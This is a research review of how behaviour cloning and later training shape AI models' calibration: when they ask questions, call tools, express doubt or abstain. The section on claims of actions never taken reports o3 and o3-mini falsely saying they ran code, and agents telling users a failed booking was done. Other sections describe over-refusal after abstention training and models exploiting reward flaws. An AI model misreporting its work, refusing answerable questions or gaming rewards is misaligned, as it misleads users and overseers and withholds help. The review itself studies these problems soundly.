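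When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more, follow-up questions in emotional support rose from 11% of turns to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. The model was therefore able to ask more often but by default did not. Even with the instruction, the points at which it asked still matched people's choices poorly.

This gap does not contradict Gao's prediction that a model will ask as often as the people who wrote its fine-tuning answers, because these supporters and teachers did not write them. To examine the training stages separately, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on a public set of synthetic chats and then trained it on preferences, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. The model's agreement with people about when to ask or acknowledge showed no trend during fine-tuning, but fell for all three kinds of turn during preference training. In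 another set of models, preference training on real human feedback made such turns 7% or 12% less frequent, depending on the method.

Only 11.8% of the fine-tuning chats contained any question from the assistant, so even a perfect clone would rarely ask. In the preference data, questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones, so preference training directly discouraged questions and is a separate cause of the gap. The experiment does not settle Gao's prediction, because it compared the fine-tuned model with the human supporters, not with the chats it had learned from.

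In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled turns from two collections of real chats with OpenAI's models and from MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. The models and the human assistants each asked a clarifying question in 2% of their turns. (The paper's headline figure, that models clarify a third as often as humans, compares the models with their own users.) But corrections and rephrased requests together made up about 23% of the turns by users of the models, if no turn counts as both, and only 7% of the turns by users of the human assistants.

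Gao predicts this pattern, an equal rate of asking with more misunderstanding, for a clone that knows less than the people it copies. However, the researchers warn that the collections are hard to compare directly, and nothing links the models' 2% to the people in MultiWOZ. The models also dealt with unclear requests by giving more than the user had asked for, which they did in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants.

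*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) found that people and models ask about different things. The study used 100 dialogues from a building game in which an architect describes a structure and a builder, who can't see the plan, places the blocks. The human builders almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase meant. When an architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder guessed, got it wrong and had to redo the work. A language model at the same point asked which of two things the architect meant. But people asked more often than models about the task as a whole, such as whether a pattern would repeat. Models that reasoned first asked more questions, and more relevant ones. These results count against the idea that models simply reproduce people's habits of asking. They are weaker evidence against Gao, because the researchers did not train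 the models to imitate these builders.

Models often recognise that a question is unclear and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Su and Cardie found that models could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when simply asked to answer. They sought clarification even less often when they also had retrieved documents to read. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that the most common failure among coding agents with only one turn is to assume a meaning without saying so. For example, an agent told to "clean up" a table may delete every row with a missing value.

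Under the Codex paper's definition, this failure to ask looks more like misalignment than incapacity, since the models can detect the ambiguity and are able to ask. Cloning would produce it if the people who wrote the example answers knew what each question meant. Preference training that favours direct answers would also produce it, and neither study separates the two causes.

### Agents that can ask their users

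Several benchmarks from 2026 give agents an incomplete instruction and a way to ask about it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran each of three models through 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 also asked for unnecessary clarification, in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. All these models were pre-trained on human writing, so that alone can't explain such large differences.

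How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the program that runs it and supplies its tools. In *AM-Bench* (2026), the rate of requests for information varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested agents that manage software systems, attributes the differences mainly to the model. Claude Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in one harness and 44.5% in another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. But one small OpenAI model asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in an independent one, perhaps because OpenAI's had a dedicated tool for asking. A clone could respond to such a tool, since the tool is part of its input. These results mean that a model has no single rate of asking to compare with a human rate.

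The agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* asked more often when the instruction didn't specify which branch or workspace to use, but no more often when a mistake could do greater damage. Careful engineers presumably ask more before a dangerous command, and a good clone would copy that. So the result probably can't be explained just by the fact that the cloning objective ignores how much damage a mistake could do.

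The most recent study, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), covers nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It took 74 web tasks with complete instructions and had another model rewrite each one as four different people might ask for it. The rewritten requests sometimes left out a requirement, which the agent could recover by asking the simulated user.

| Model | Runs with a question, information tasks | Runs with a question, action tasks | Questions asked | Share about something the user left out |
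|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

Across nine models, 24% of the agents' questions concerned something the user had omitted, 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant to the requirements. The omissions were concentrated in the information tasks, where the agents asked least. On action tasks, agents asked for confirmation in 78% of runs where the user had told them to check first, but in only 16% of runs where the user had told them to go ahead.

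Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not help. Its average task completion on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, which is within the margin of error. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user sometimes invented a requirement and the agent followed it.

*AM-Bench* gives a more optimistic estimate, that agents with an incomplete goal would complete 15.4 percentage points more if they received the information they request. The value of a question evidently depends on what the agent asks and who answers. These agent benchmarks show whether agents ask well, but they don't test whether cloning is the cause, because none includes a human baseline or reports how often the models' demonstrators asked.

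### Calculators and search engines

Gao's calculator case suggests that a model that has read far more than its demonstrators will look things up too often. *SMART* (2025) found that Llama and Mistral models often used tools for questions they could have answered from their own knowledge. Two agent programs, XAgent and AgentGPT, also called tools repeatedly across 50 tasks that needed none. In some cases, using a tool led a model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without one.

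Unnecessary tool calls can reduce accuracy as well as take time. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a search. A model that is right 97% of the time from memory has an average penalty of 0.3 per question. If it always searches and is then right 95% of the time, its average penalty is 1.5.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) distinguishes redundant calls, for things the model already knows, from calls to irrelevant tools that the model wrongly expects to fill a gap in its reasoning. Copying a less knowledgeable person could explain the redundant calls but not the irrelevant ones, because a person familiar with the tools would not use one that can't help.

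A model's internal activity may also show whether it needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict this from the activity at the end of the question. Prompting the model to call tools less often gave only limited control, and on hard tasks accuracy fell a lot for each call avoided this way.

An ideal clone would ignore such a sign, because it did not affect when the demonstrators used a search engine. But a model would also overuse tools if its fine-tuning examples always contained a call, or if later training rewarded correct answers without penalizing calls. The studies did not vary what the demonstrators knew, so their results do not show which of these causes led to the overuse.

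Models also make too few calls. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested a system in which one model delegates work to others that search or write code. The main model often stopped at a plausible guess from memory when it had no reasoning step, but went on to check the guess when it had one. Gao's argument allows for too few calls, but here the error depended on whether the same system reasoned first. As with clarifying questions, part of the problem may be that the model acts before it has worked out what it doesn't know.

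### Doubt in reasoning

Self-distillation provides a better-controlled test, because teacher and student have the same abilities and differ only in their information. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written with the solution in view, it did worse on the 2024 AIME and on two other tests. Its score fell from 37.92% to 12.71% on the 2025 AIME and from 92.19% to 65.52% on MATH500, an easier set of problems. After fine-tuning on unaided answers, those two scores were 40.00% and 90.93%.

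On-policy training did not solve the problem. In this form of self-distillation, the student wrote its own answers to about 14,000 mathematics problems, and the teacher, which could see a correct solution, gave its probabilities for each next token. The student's accuracy fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and about 15% on the AMC, another competition, and it used words of doubt much less often. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers instead raised the AIME score from 54.7% to 56.0% and the AMC score from 89.3% to 91.1%, and made words of doubt a little more common. In self-distillation, the student lost less accuracy if the teacher saw only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning behind it.

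These results isolate the effect of the knowledge mismatch better than the evidence on questions or tools does, because reducing the teacher's information reduced the harm. The teacher here is a copy of the model, but a person who writes out a worked solution is in a similar position, because they usually know the answer before they start.

The effect can also reinforce itself. Kim and colleagues got their best results with a fixed teacher. When they slowly updated the teacher to follow the student, the answers became shorter and accuracy fell further. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then made the student even more confident.

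The drop in expressions of doubt might only be a side effect of whatever lowered accuracy. To check, the researchers went back to reinforcement learning and penalised the model each time it wrote one of the ten words they had counted as signs of doubt, even in a correct answer. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under self-distillation. No teacher saw a solution in this experiment, so discouraging doubt was enough to lower accuracy. But the list included words with other uses, such as "check" and "actually", so the penalty may have disrupted the model's writing in other ways too.

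An earlier study by most of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), removed doubt in another way. They told models to solve problems without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct answers. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 6.7% in one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% in another. These percentages would fit a 30-question test that each model took once. If so, one model went from four correct answers to two and the other from five to one, which is little evidence for a general conclusion.

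Removing doubt can be harmless when the test resembles the training. In chemistry, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate than reinforcement learning did. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, which also appear in the test. They then trained a model on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems with answers up to eight times shorter. At 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar problems, the model did worse after self-distillation than before training, and the drop in performance was largest with the smallest training set.

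A student that keeps seeing the same few kinds of question can learn a method for each and stop needing to see the solution. This fits the rule from robotics that a teacher's extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it. The student can't reconstruct it on an unfamiliar problem, and it has also lost the habit of questioning its first attempt.

### Claims of actions never taken

In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had claimed to run code on its own laptop. o3 has no laptop, so that detail presumably came from copying human text. Someone who writes "I ran this on my laptop" in a forum has usually done so, but the text contains only the statement. A clone therefore learns to write the sentence where a person would, without running the code. This doesn't tell us whether later training made such claims rarer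 or more common.

Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover describe similar behaviour in a smaller model, o3-mini, which they asked to carry out a program exactly as written and report the result. They note that when a model doesn't show its reasoning, a false claim to have done the task could come from hallucination, a tendency to please the user or deliberate deception. They interpret o3-mini's written reasoning as intentional deception, and suggest that the explanation is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering. If a model's reasoning shows that it hasn't done the task, that fact is already in its input, so a missing fact can't explain the false claim.

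Reinforcement learning could also encourage these claims. If training scores only the final answer, a lucky guess presented as a computed result gets the same reward as a real computation. A model may also have no record of what it did, for example if the developer deletes its reasoning after each turn. If the user then asks how it got a number, it has to reconstruct an account, and the accounts in its training text mostly come from people who did the work they describe.

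Current models still misreport what they have done, some much more often than others. Li and colleagues examined runs in which an agent scored lower on a rewritten request than on the original instruction, and had a model compare the agent's final message with the outcome. The two were inconsistent in 45% of these runs on information tasks and 26% on action tasks. The respective rates were 12% and 14% for GPT-6 Astra, 24% and 6% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 60% and 28% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to book a trip for the wrong year and failed to get past the passenger form, but told the user that it had arranged the checkout. The rates cover only unsuccessful runs and count every kind of inaccurate report, not only claims of actions never taken.

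The simulated users often believed the false reports. In failed action tasks where the user had not asked the agent to stop early, Li and colleagues found that users thought the agent had done the task in 55% of cases after a false report, compared with 41% after an accurate one. Users also rated the agent higher after a false report. A developer who trained a model on ratings given before users check the result could reward false reports, even if the model had never learned them from people.

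## How can training be changed so that the model acts on what it knows itself?

In the parcel example, the best person to clone was a new employee who knew none of the tenants and phoned about every parcel. A developer who has only experienced staff can sometimes get a similar result by hiding part of the task from them while they demonstrate it.

### Blindfolding the demonstrator

In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people play a maze game while seeing only the area right around their character, so the players had to explore. They then trained the clone to imitate the players from recordings that showed the whole maze.

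Their theory concerns a clone that trains on some tasks and then faces new ones of the same kind. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the clone's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most proportional to

E + √(I/m).

Here m is the number of different tasks the human demonstrated. I is the mutual information between the task and the human's internal picture of it, which measures how much the human's decisions depend on facts specific to one task. E is how often the human's actions differ from the best ones. Suppose a player can tell 1,024 equally likely mazes apart and plays each in its own way, so that I is 10 bits. A blindfold that lets through only 5 bits shrinks √(I/m) as much as doubling the number of demonstrated mazes would.

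Hiding information can increase E, because a blindfolded player takes detours. But if only reaching the goal counts and the player always reaches it, E can stay at zero. The formula gives only an upper limit, so lowering that limit does not guarantee a better clone.

The clone improved in the experiments. The table shows how clones that learned from the same 100 mazes performed on new ones.

| Who the clone copied | Recordings | Total steps recorded | Average score in new mazes |
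|---|---|---|---|
| Players who saw the whole maze | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Players who saw the whole maze | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded players | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Blindfolded players took longer routes, so their recordings contained more steps, but the second row shows that extra steps alone did not help much. In a larger experiment with 200 mazes, both kinds of clone came close to the maximum score on the mazes they had trained on, but only the clone of the blindfolded players kept improving on new mazes. The same happened in heist, a harder game in which the player collects keys for coloured locks before reaching a gem.

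The ordinary clone could see the whole maze, so it saw everything the players had seen. This makes the result closer to Gao's calculator case. A person can trace a route through an unfamiliar maze at a glance, and the network apparently could not. Someone who can't trace the route can still get through by walking down corridors and turning back at dead ends.

Zisselman and colleagues then had a real robot arm fit pegs of ten shapes into matching holes. People steered the arm while watching images from cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded recordings, software masked the hole, so the person had to try different angles. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations per training shape, trained on between two and five shapes, and gave each clone 24 attempts at every shape. Cloning the blindfolded people worked better on all the shapes than cloning people who could see the hole. They also ran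 a comparison with two training shapes, in which random noise replaced the mask in some conditions.

| What the people saw | People's success | Clone: square (trained) | Clone: star (trained) | Clone: plus (new) | Clone: ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Mildest noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Heaviest noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
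| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The improvement on the trained shapes suggests that exploration also helps with small disturbances, such as a change in lighting. But the approach has a limit, because people who could hardly see through the heaviest noise often failed, and their clone did too. Zisselman and colleagues say each kind of task may need its own blindfold, and they leave open how to decide how much to hide.

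The clone needs a memory, because what it should try next depends on what has already failed. Mistakes made while exploring must also be easy to recover from. A robot that misses the hole can try again, but a blindfolded driver who takes the wrong road at a fork cannot if there is no way back.

A blindfold can hide only what the demonstrator observes during the task. A clinic can cover the appointment book, but it can't make its receptionist forget patients she has known for years, so it would have to record a new receptionist instead. Hiding too much is also a problem, because if the demonstrator has to look for a fact that the clone already has, the clone learns to look for it too.

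### Fitting the answers to the model's knowledge

People who write example answers for a language model can't set aside what they know, but a developer can edit their answers afterwards. *R-Tuning* (2023) proposed first identifying the training questions that go beyond the model's own knowledge, then fine-tuning the model to answer the questions it knows and decline the others. Whether the model declines then depends on its own knowledge rather than the writer's.

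Meta adopted a version of the idea for its Llama 3 models. According to the company's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), post-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took a passage from the pre-training data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and then had the model answer the question several times without seeing the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, they trained the model on a refusal written by Llama 3. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists later methods, which train the model to prefer admitting ignorance over answering wrongly, add a special "rejection" token, or label each answer "sure" or "unsure" after it is given.

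Models trained in these ways often decline questions they could have answered, which *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls over-refusal. The paper reports that the basic method lowered the share of correct answers from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It gives two causes of over-refusal.

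One cause is that very similar questions can receive opposite training answers. Suppose a model gets each of two related questions right half the time. If the developer tests each question once, chance determines whether its training answer is the fact or "I don't know", so half the time one question gets the fact and the other gets "I don't know". The model can't learn a sensible rule from such examples.

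The other cause is that fine-tuning changes what the model can recall. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on questions that it already answered correctly with high certainty. The probability of the right answer then rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where the original model had put it below 0.5. A developer who labels questions before training may therefore teach the model to decline some that it becomes able to answer during training.

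To remedy this, they first fine-tune a trial copy of the model on familiar questions and measure which unknown questions it gets better at. They remove the "I don't know" examples for those questions and, from the rest, keep the examples on which the model is least certain. They report less over-refusal and better overall performance.

The same difficulty affects evaluation. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts a question as known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning, and scores the fine-tuned model on whether it abstains from the rest. A model that learned the answer to one of these during fine-tuning could lose credit for giving it.

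### Editing single claims

Long answers usually mix facts that the model knows with facts that it doesn't, so declining the whole question wastes the known ones. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, edit each answer claim by claim. Their method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. A helper model splits the human-written answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
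2. The model that is about to be fine-tuned answers each question twice, before any fine-tuning.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it.
4. The helper rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little remains.

The researchers applied Recall Rewrite to human-written answers to 3,468 prompts, which kept about 79% of the factual claims. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the rewritten answers, then asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The table compares Recall Rewrite with ordinary fine-tuning and three other ways to fit answers to the model's knowledge.

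| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| The model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Human answers without claims that the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 with the original answers to about 2,000 with Recall Rewrite, while supported claims fell by half. Removing improbable claims cut unsupported claims by about a third and left the number of supported ones almost unchanged. Training on the model's own unchecked answers did not help, presumably because those answers contain its errors too.

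Becker and colleagues found that when Recall Rewrite refused, the ordinarily fine-tuned model had almost always invented facts about the same subject. The model therefore had a usable signal of what it didn't know, although in a second test it also declined some well-known subjects. They conclude that training on answers beyond the model's knowledge causes hallucination. The experiment shows less about how this happens, because removing unknown facts prevents both the habit of guessing and the interference between new and old facts that Kaplan and colleagues found. The increase in refusals fits the habit of guessing better, since reduced forgetting alone would not explain it.

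*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that come with retrieved documents, reports less favourable results for models trained to abstain. Three such models declined more of the unanswerable questions but also attempted fewer of the answerable ones, so the training did not improve the usual trade-off between the two. The accuracy of one model with 3 billion parameters fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. On the 395 answerable questions that the trained model declined, the original model had been right 43.2% of the time, only slightly below its average, so the refusals hardly distinguished what the original model knew from what it did not. However, the trained model had learned to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory.

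### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise reward instead of imitating the human. Gao argued in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that a consistently overconfident or underconfident agent gets less reward, so this training should make it calibrated. In the parcel example, this works if the reward reflects the costs of calls and wrong deliveries, because the model then gets more reward by phoning every time than by guessing.

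The argument fails if a mistake is penalised no more than admitting ignorance. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. This favours guessing for the same reason as the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. *TruthRL* (2025) found that this kind of reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites a related finding from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, that fine-tuning models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

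OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that calibration got worse after post-training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that standard reinforcement learning often worsens calibration. But GPT-4's post-training also included fine-tuning on example answers, so the comparison can't show which stage was responsible. Damani and colleagues also cite evidence that the confidence that models trained on human feedback state in words can be more accurate than their token probabilities. These models may therefore keep some of their knowledge about what they know.

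### Charging for mistakes and misstated confidence

One remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

by answering, so it should answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 this threshold is 50%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. A model that is 70% sure earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by answering in the first case and 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 in the second, where it should abstain. With λ = 0, it should always guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule and points out that it provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right.

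The other remedy is to make the model state a confidence q with every answer and score that number too. Damani and colleagues use the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward works out to

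p² − (q − p)².

The model maximises this by choosing the answer with the highest p and setting q = p. Suppose its best answer is right 70% of the time. It scores 0.49 on average if it claims 70% confidence and 0.40 if it claims certainty. If it instead gives an answer that is right 30% of the time and claims 30% confidence, it scores 0.09 on average.

The separate reward for correctness is necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and honestly states a confidence of 0.3 earns −0.21 on average. It could instead give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and earn 0, the highest possible score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of such rewards and reports that models exploit some of them on practical datasets.

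Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information to be sure of the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Reward in training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
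|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse only on the other datasets. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell along with the error rate, to 0.37. This equals the share of questions the model got wrong, as it would if the model always claimed certainty. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training on mathematics, calibration error on unrelated questions similarly rose from 0.45 to 0.49 under the right-or-wrong reward, but fell to 0.25 with the confidence term.

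Asking a model to think about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than rewarding it for being calibrated. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its doubts lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward still had an error of 0.09 when the prompt told it to skip the analysis. These experiments support a narrower version of Gao's claim, that reward produces calibration if the reward depends on calibration. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

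### When a penalty makes the model stop answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a neural network trained with a penalty for wrong answers can end up always abstaining, because it moves towards the best policy in small steps. The penalty would be safe for an agent that found the best policy immediately.

Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9, and half of the training questions are easy ones that the model gets right 95% of the time, while the other half are hard ones that it gets right 20% of the time. It earns an average of 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 for answering an easy question and 0.2 − 9 × 0.8 = −7 for answering a hard one. Answering everything earns −3.25 per question on average. The model should keep answering the easy questions, but the same parameters control its tendency to answer both kinds. The large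 losses on hard questions lower this tendency everywhere before the model learns to tell the two kinds apart.

A model that has almost stopped answering may be unable to recover. Training changes the probability s that the model answers by adjusting an internal score, and each adjustment is multiplied by s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages the model's probabilities from moving away from their starting values and should prevent such drift. But Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the score is multiplied by the same factor, so it shrinks along with the effect of the reward.

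The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. On 500 questions that the model had answered very reliably, its median probability of answering fell from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else, the median stayed at 1. All three repetitions gave the same result. A model with 7 billion parameters stopped answering as quickly and, after about 6,000 steps, began answering most of the questions again, but the researchers ran that experiment only once.

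A common training algorithm, GRPO, can also change the penalty for wrong answers without the developer noticing. It draws a group of responses to each question and divides their rewards by the spread of rewards in the group. If one response is wrong and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so −9 has the same effect as −1. Once a model rarely answers, a threshold the developer set at 90% in effect becomes 50%. *KARL* (2026) also found too much abstention early in training with fixed rewards. In groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO reinforced abstaining as long as it earned any more reward than a wrong answer.

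*TruthRL* nevertheless kept a moderate level of abstention with a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because the division does not affect a penalty of 1 and the collapse happens only on training data where answering every question loses on average. They chose their own data to meet this condition. Their model's first token determined whether it answered, so they did not test freely worded refusals.

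Che and colleagues keep abstention out of training. The model answers every question, and training scores both its correctness and a reported confidence, much as Damani and colleagues do. After training, the developer picks a threshold and shows only the answers whose confidence is above it. With this method, the small model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A linear classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result does not show that the model could have stated it in words. Che and colleagues also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, a calibrated model with probability p of answering correctly has an expected reward of p². This is nearly flat close to zero, so the model gains little by improving on questions it almost never gets right.

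A threshold chosen after training can also be adjusted for different users. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with one fixed penalty gives only one balance between accuracy and the number of questions answered, whereas a medical user and a quiz player may want different ones. The alternative is to state the required confidence in the prompt, but according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), earlier models responded poorly to such instructions. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer whenever it was at least 10% sure, and the wording of the option to abstain often mattered more than the stated stakes.

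### Starting from a clone that never asks

All these rewards act only on responses that the model already produces sometimes, because reinforcement learning samples actions from the current policy and makes the successful ones more likely. A clone of delivery staff who always know the right door would never phone, so rewarding phone calls would not change its behaviour. In practice, though, a neural network gives every action some small probability. If the clone phones in about one attempt in 10,000 and the algorithm samples 16 attempts per parcel, a call appears for only about one parcel in 600.

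The simplest solution is to add examples of the missing behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that first fine-tuning a model on examples of abstaining can help it abstain when it should, if done carefully. For the delivery clone, the examples could be recordings of blindfolded staff.

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) change the cloning step instead. A limited set of recordings may omit something that the demonstrator does occasionally. If the staff make a phone call for 2% of parcels, there is a 36% chance that 50 recordings contain no call. A plain clone trained on those 50 recordings would then give phoning a probability of zero, and Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning which relies on the clone's own attempts may never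 be able to match the demonstrator.

Their method takes account of uncertainty about what the demonstrator would do. For a situation that the recordings cover, it replaces the observed frequency of an action with

(times the demonstrator took the action + 1) / (recordings of the situation + number of possible actions).

If the 50 recordings show the front door 35 times, the back door 15 times and no phone calls, the formula gives probabilities of 36/53, 16/53 and 1/53, so phoning gets 1.9%. The method then mixes a small enough share of this policy into the plain clone to keep the clone's performance guarantee. Adding the same amount of random behaviour everywhere would be worse, because it would also change what the clone does in situations where the recordings leave no doubt about what to do.

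Robot movements are continuous, so researchers can't count them this way. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train several predictors on different random samples of the recordings. They add more noise to the recorded movements where the predictors disagree, then train the clone on the noisy movements.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the plain clone succeeded 22.2% of the time and the new clone 23.5%. The researchers then used 2,000 attempts to learn which actions tend to succeed, and had each clone generate several actions and take the most promising. Success rose to 36.3% with the plain clone, 47.6% with a clone that had the same amount of noise everywhere, and 63.4% with the new clone. On a real robot picking up a banana, 100 attempts raised the plain clone's successes from 2 to 10 out of 20, and the new clone's from 4 to 16. The improvement was small on some other simulated tasks, but the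 new method was rarely worse than plain cloning.

The guarantee covers only actions that the demonstrator takes, in proportion to how often they take them. If the staff never phone, 5,000 recordings without a call reduce the formula's probability of a call to 1/5,003, and more recordings reduce it further. The formula then correctly predicts that the staff won't phone, although the clone should. The call is missing because of what the staff knew, not because there were too few recordings. Counterfactual teaching has the same limit, and ADVISOR can learn to phone only if the student happens to try it.

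### A penalty that leaves calibration free to change

Gao expected the usual combination of cloning followed by reinforcement learning to have the problems of either method, both or neither, depending on how far reinforcement learning moves the model. The clone's miscalibration remains if the model moves too little, but moving too far lets the model exploit flaws in the reward, which AI researchers call goodharting. The KL penalty is meant to limit goodharting, but it penalises changes in calibration like any other change.

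Suppose the delivery clone makes a phone call for about 1% of parcels and leaves another 1% in the street. Always doing either one would add −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the KL penalty. A flaw in the reward, such as a bonus for speed, might favour leaving parcels in the street. Lowering the penalty to allow more calls also lowers the penalty for abandoning parcels. Gao therefore doubted that adjusting the size of the penalty would be enough. He proposed a different measure of distance that would penalise the model very little for correcting its calibration and very heavily for changing anything else.

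It is unclear whether anyone has built such a penalty. Che and colleagues provide a formula that could be a starting point. They show that, for a model that either answers or declines, the total KL penalty is

KL(decision) + P(answer) × KL(answers) + P(decline) × KL(refusals),

where the first term covers the choice between answering and declining, and the other two cover the wording of each kind of response. A developer could give the first term a small weight and the others a large one. The model could then become more cautious at little cost but would pay heavily for changing what its answers say.

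But their experiments also show a danger in this design. When the model stopped answering, its decisions changed completely, but its answers were almost as accurate as before when it was forced to give them. The modified penalty would have discouraged that collapse even less. A developer would need to relax the penalty only for changes that improve calibration, and recognising those changes requires knowing which answers are correct.

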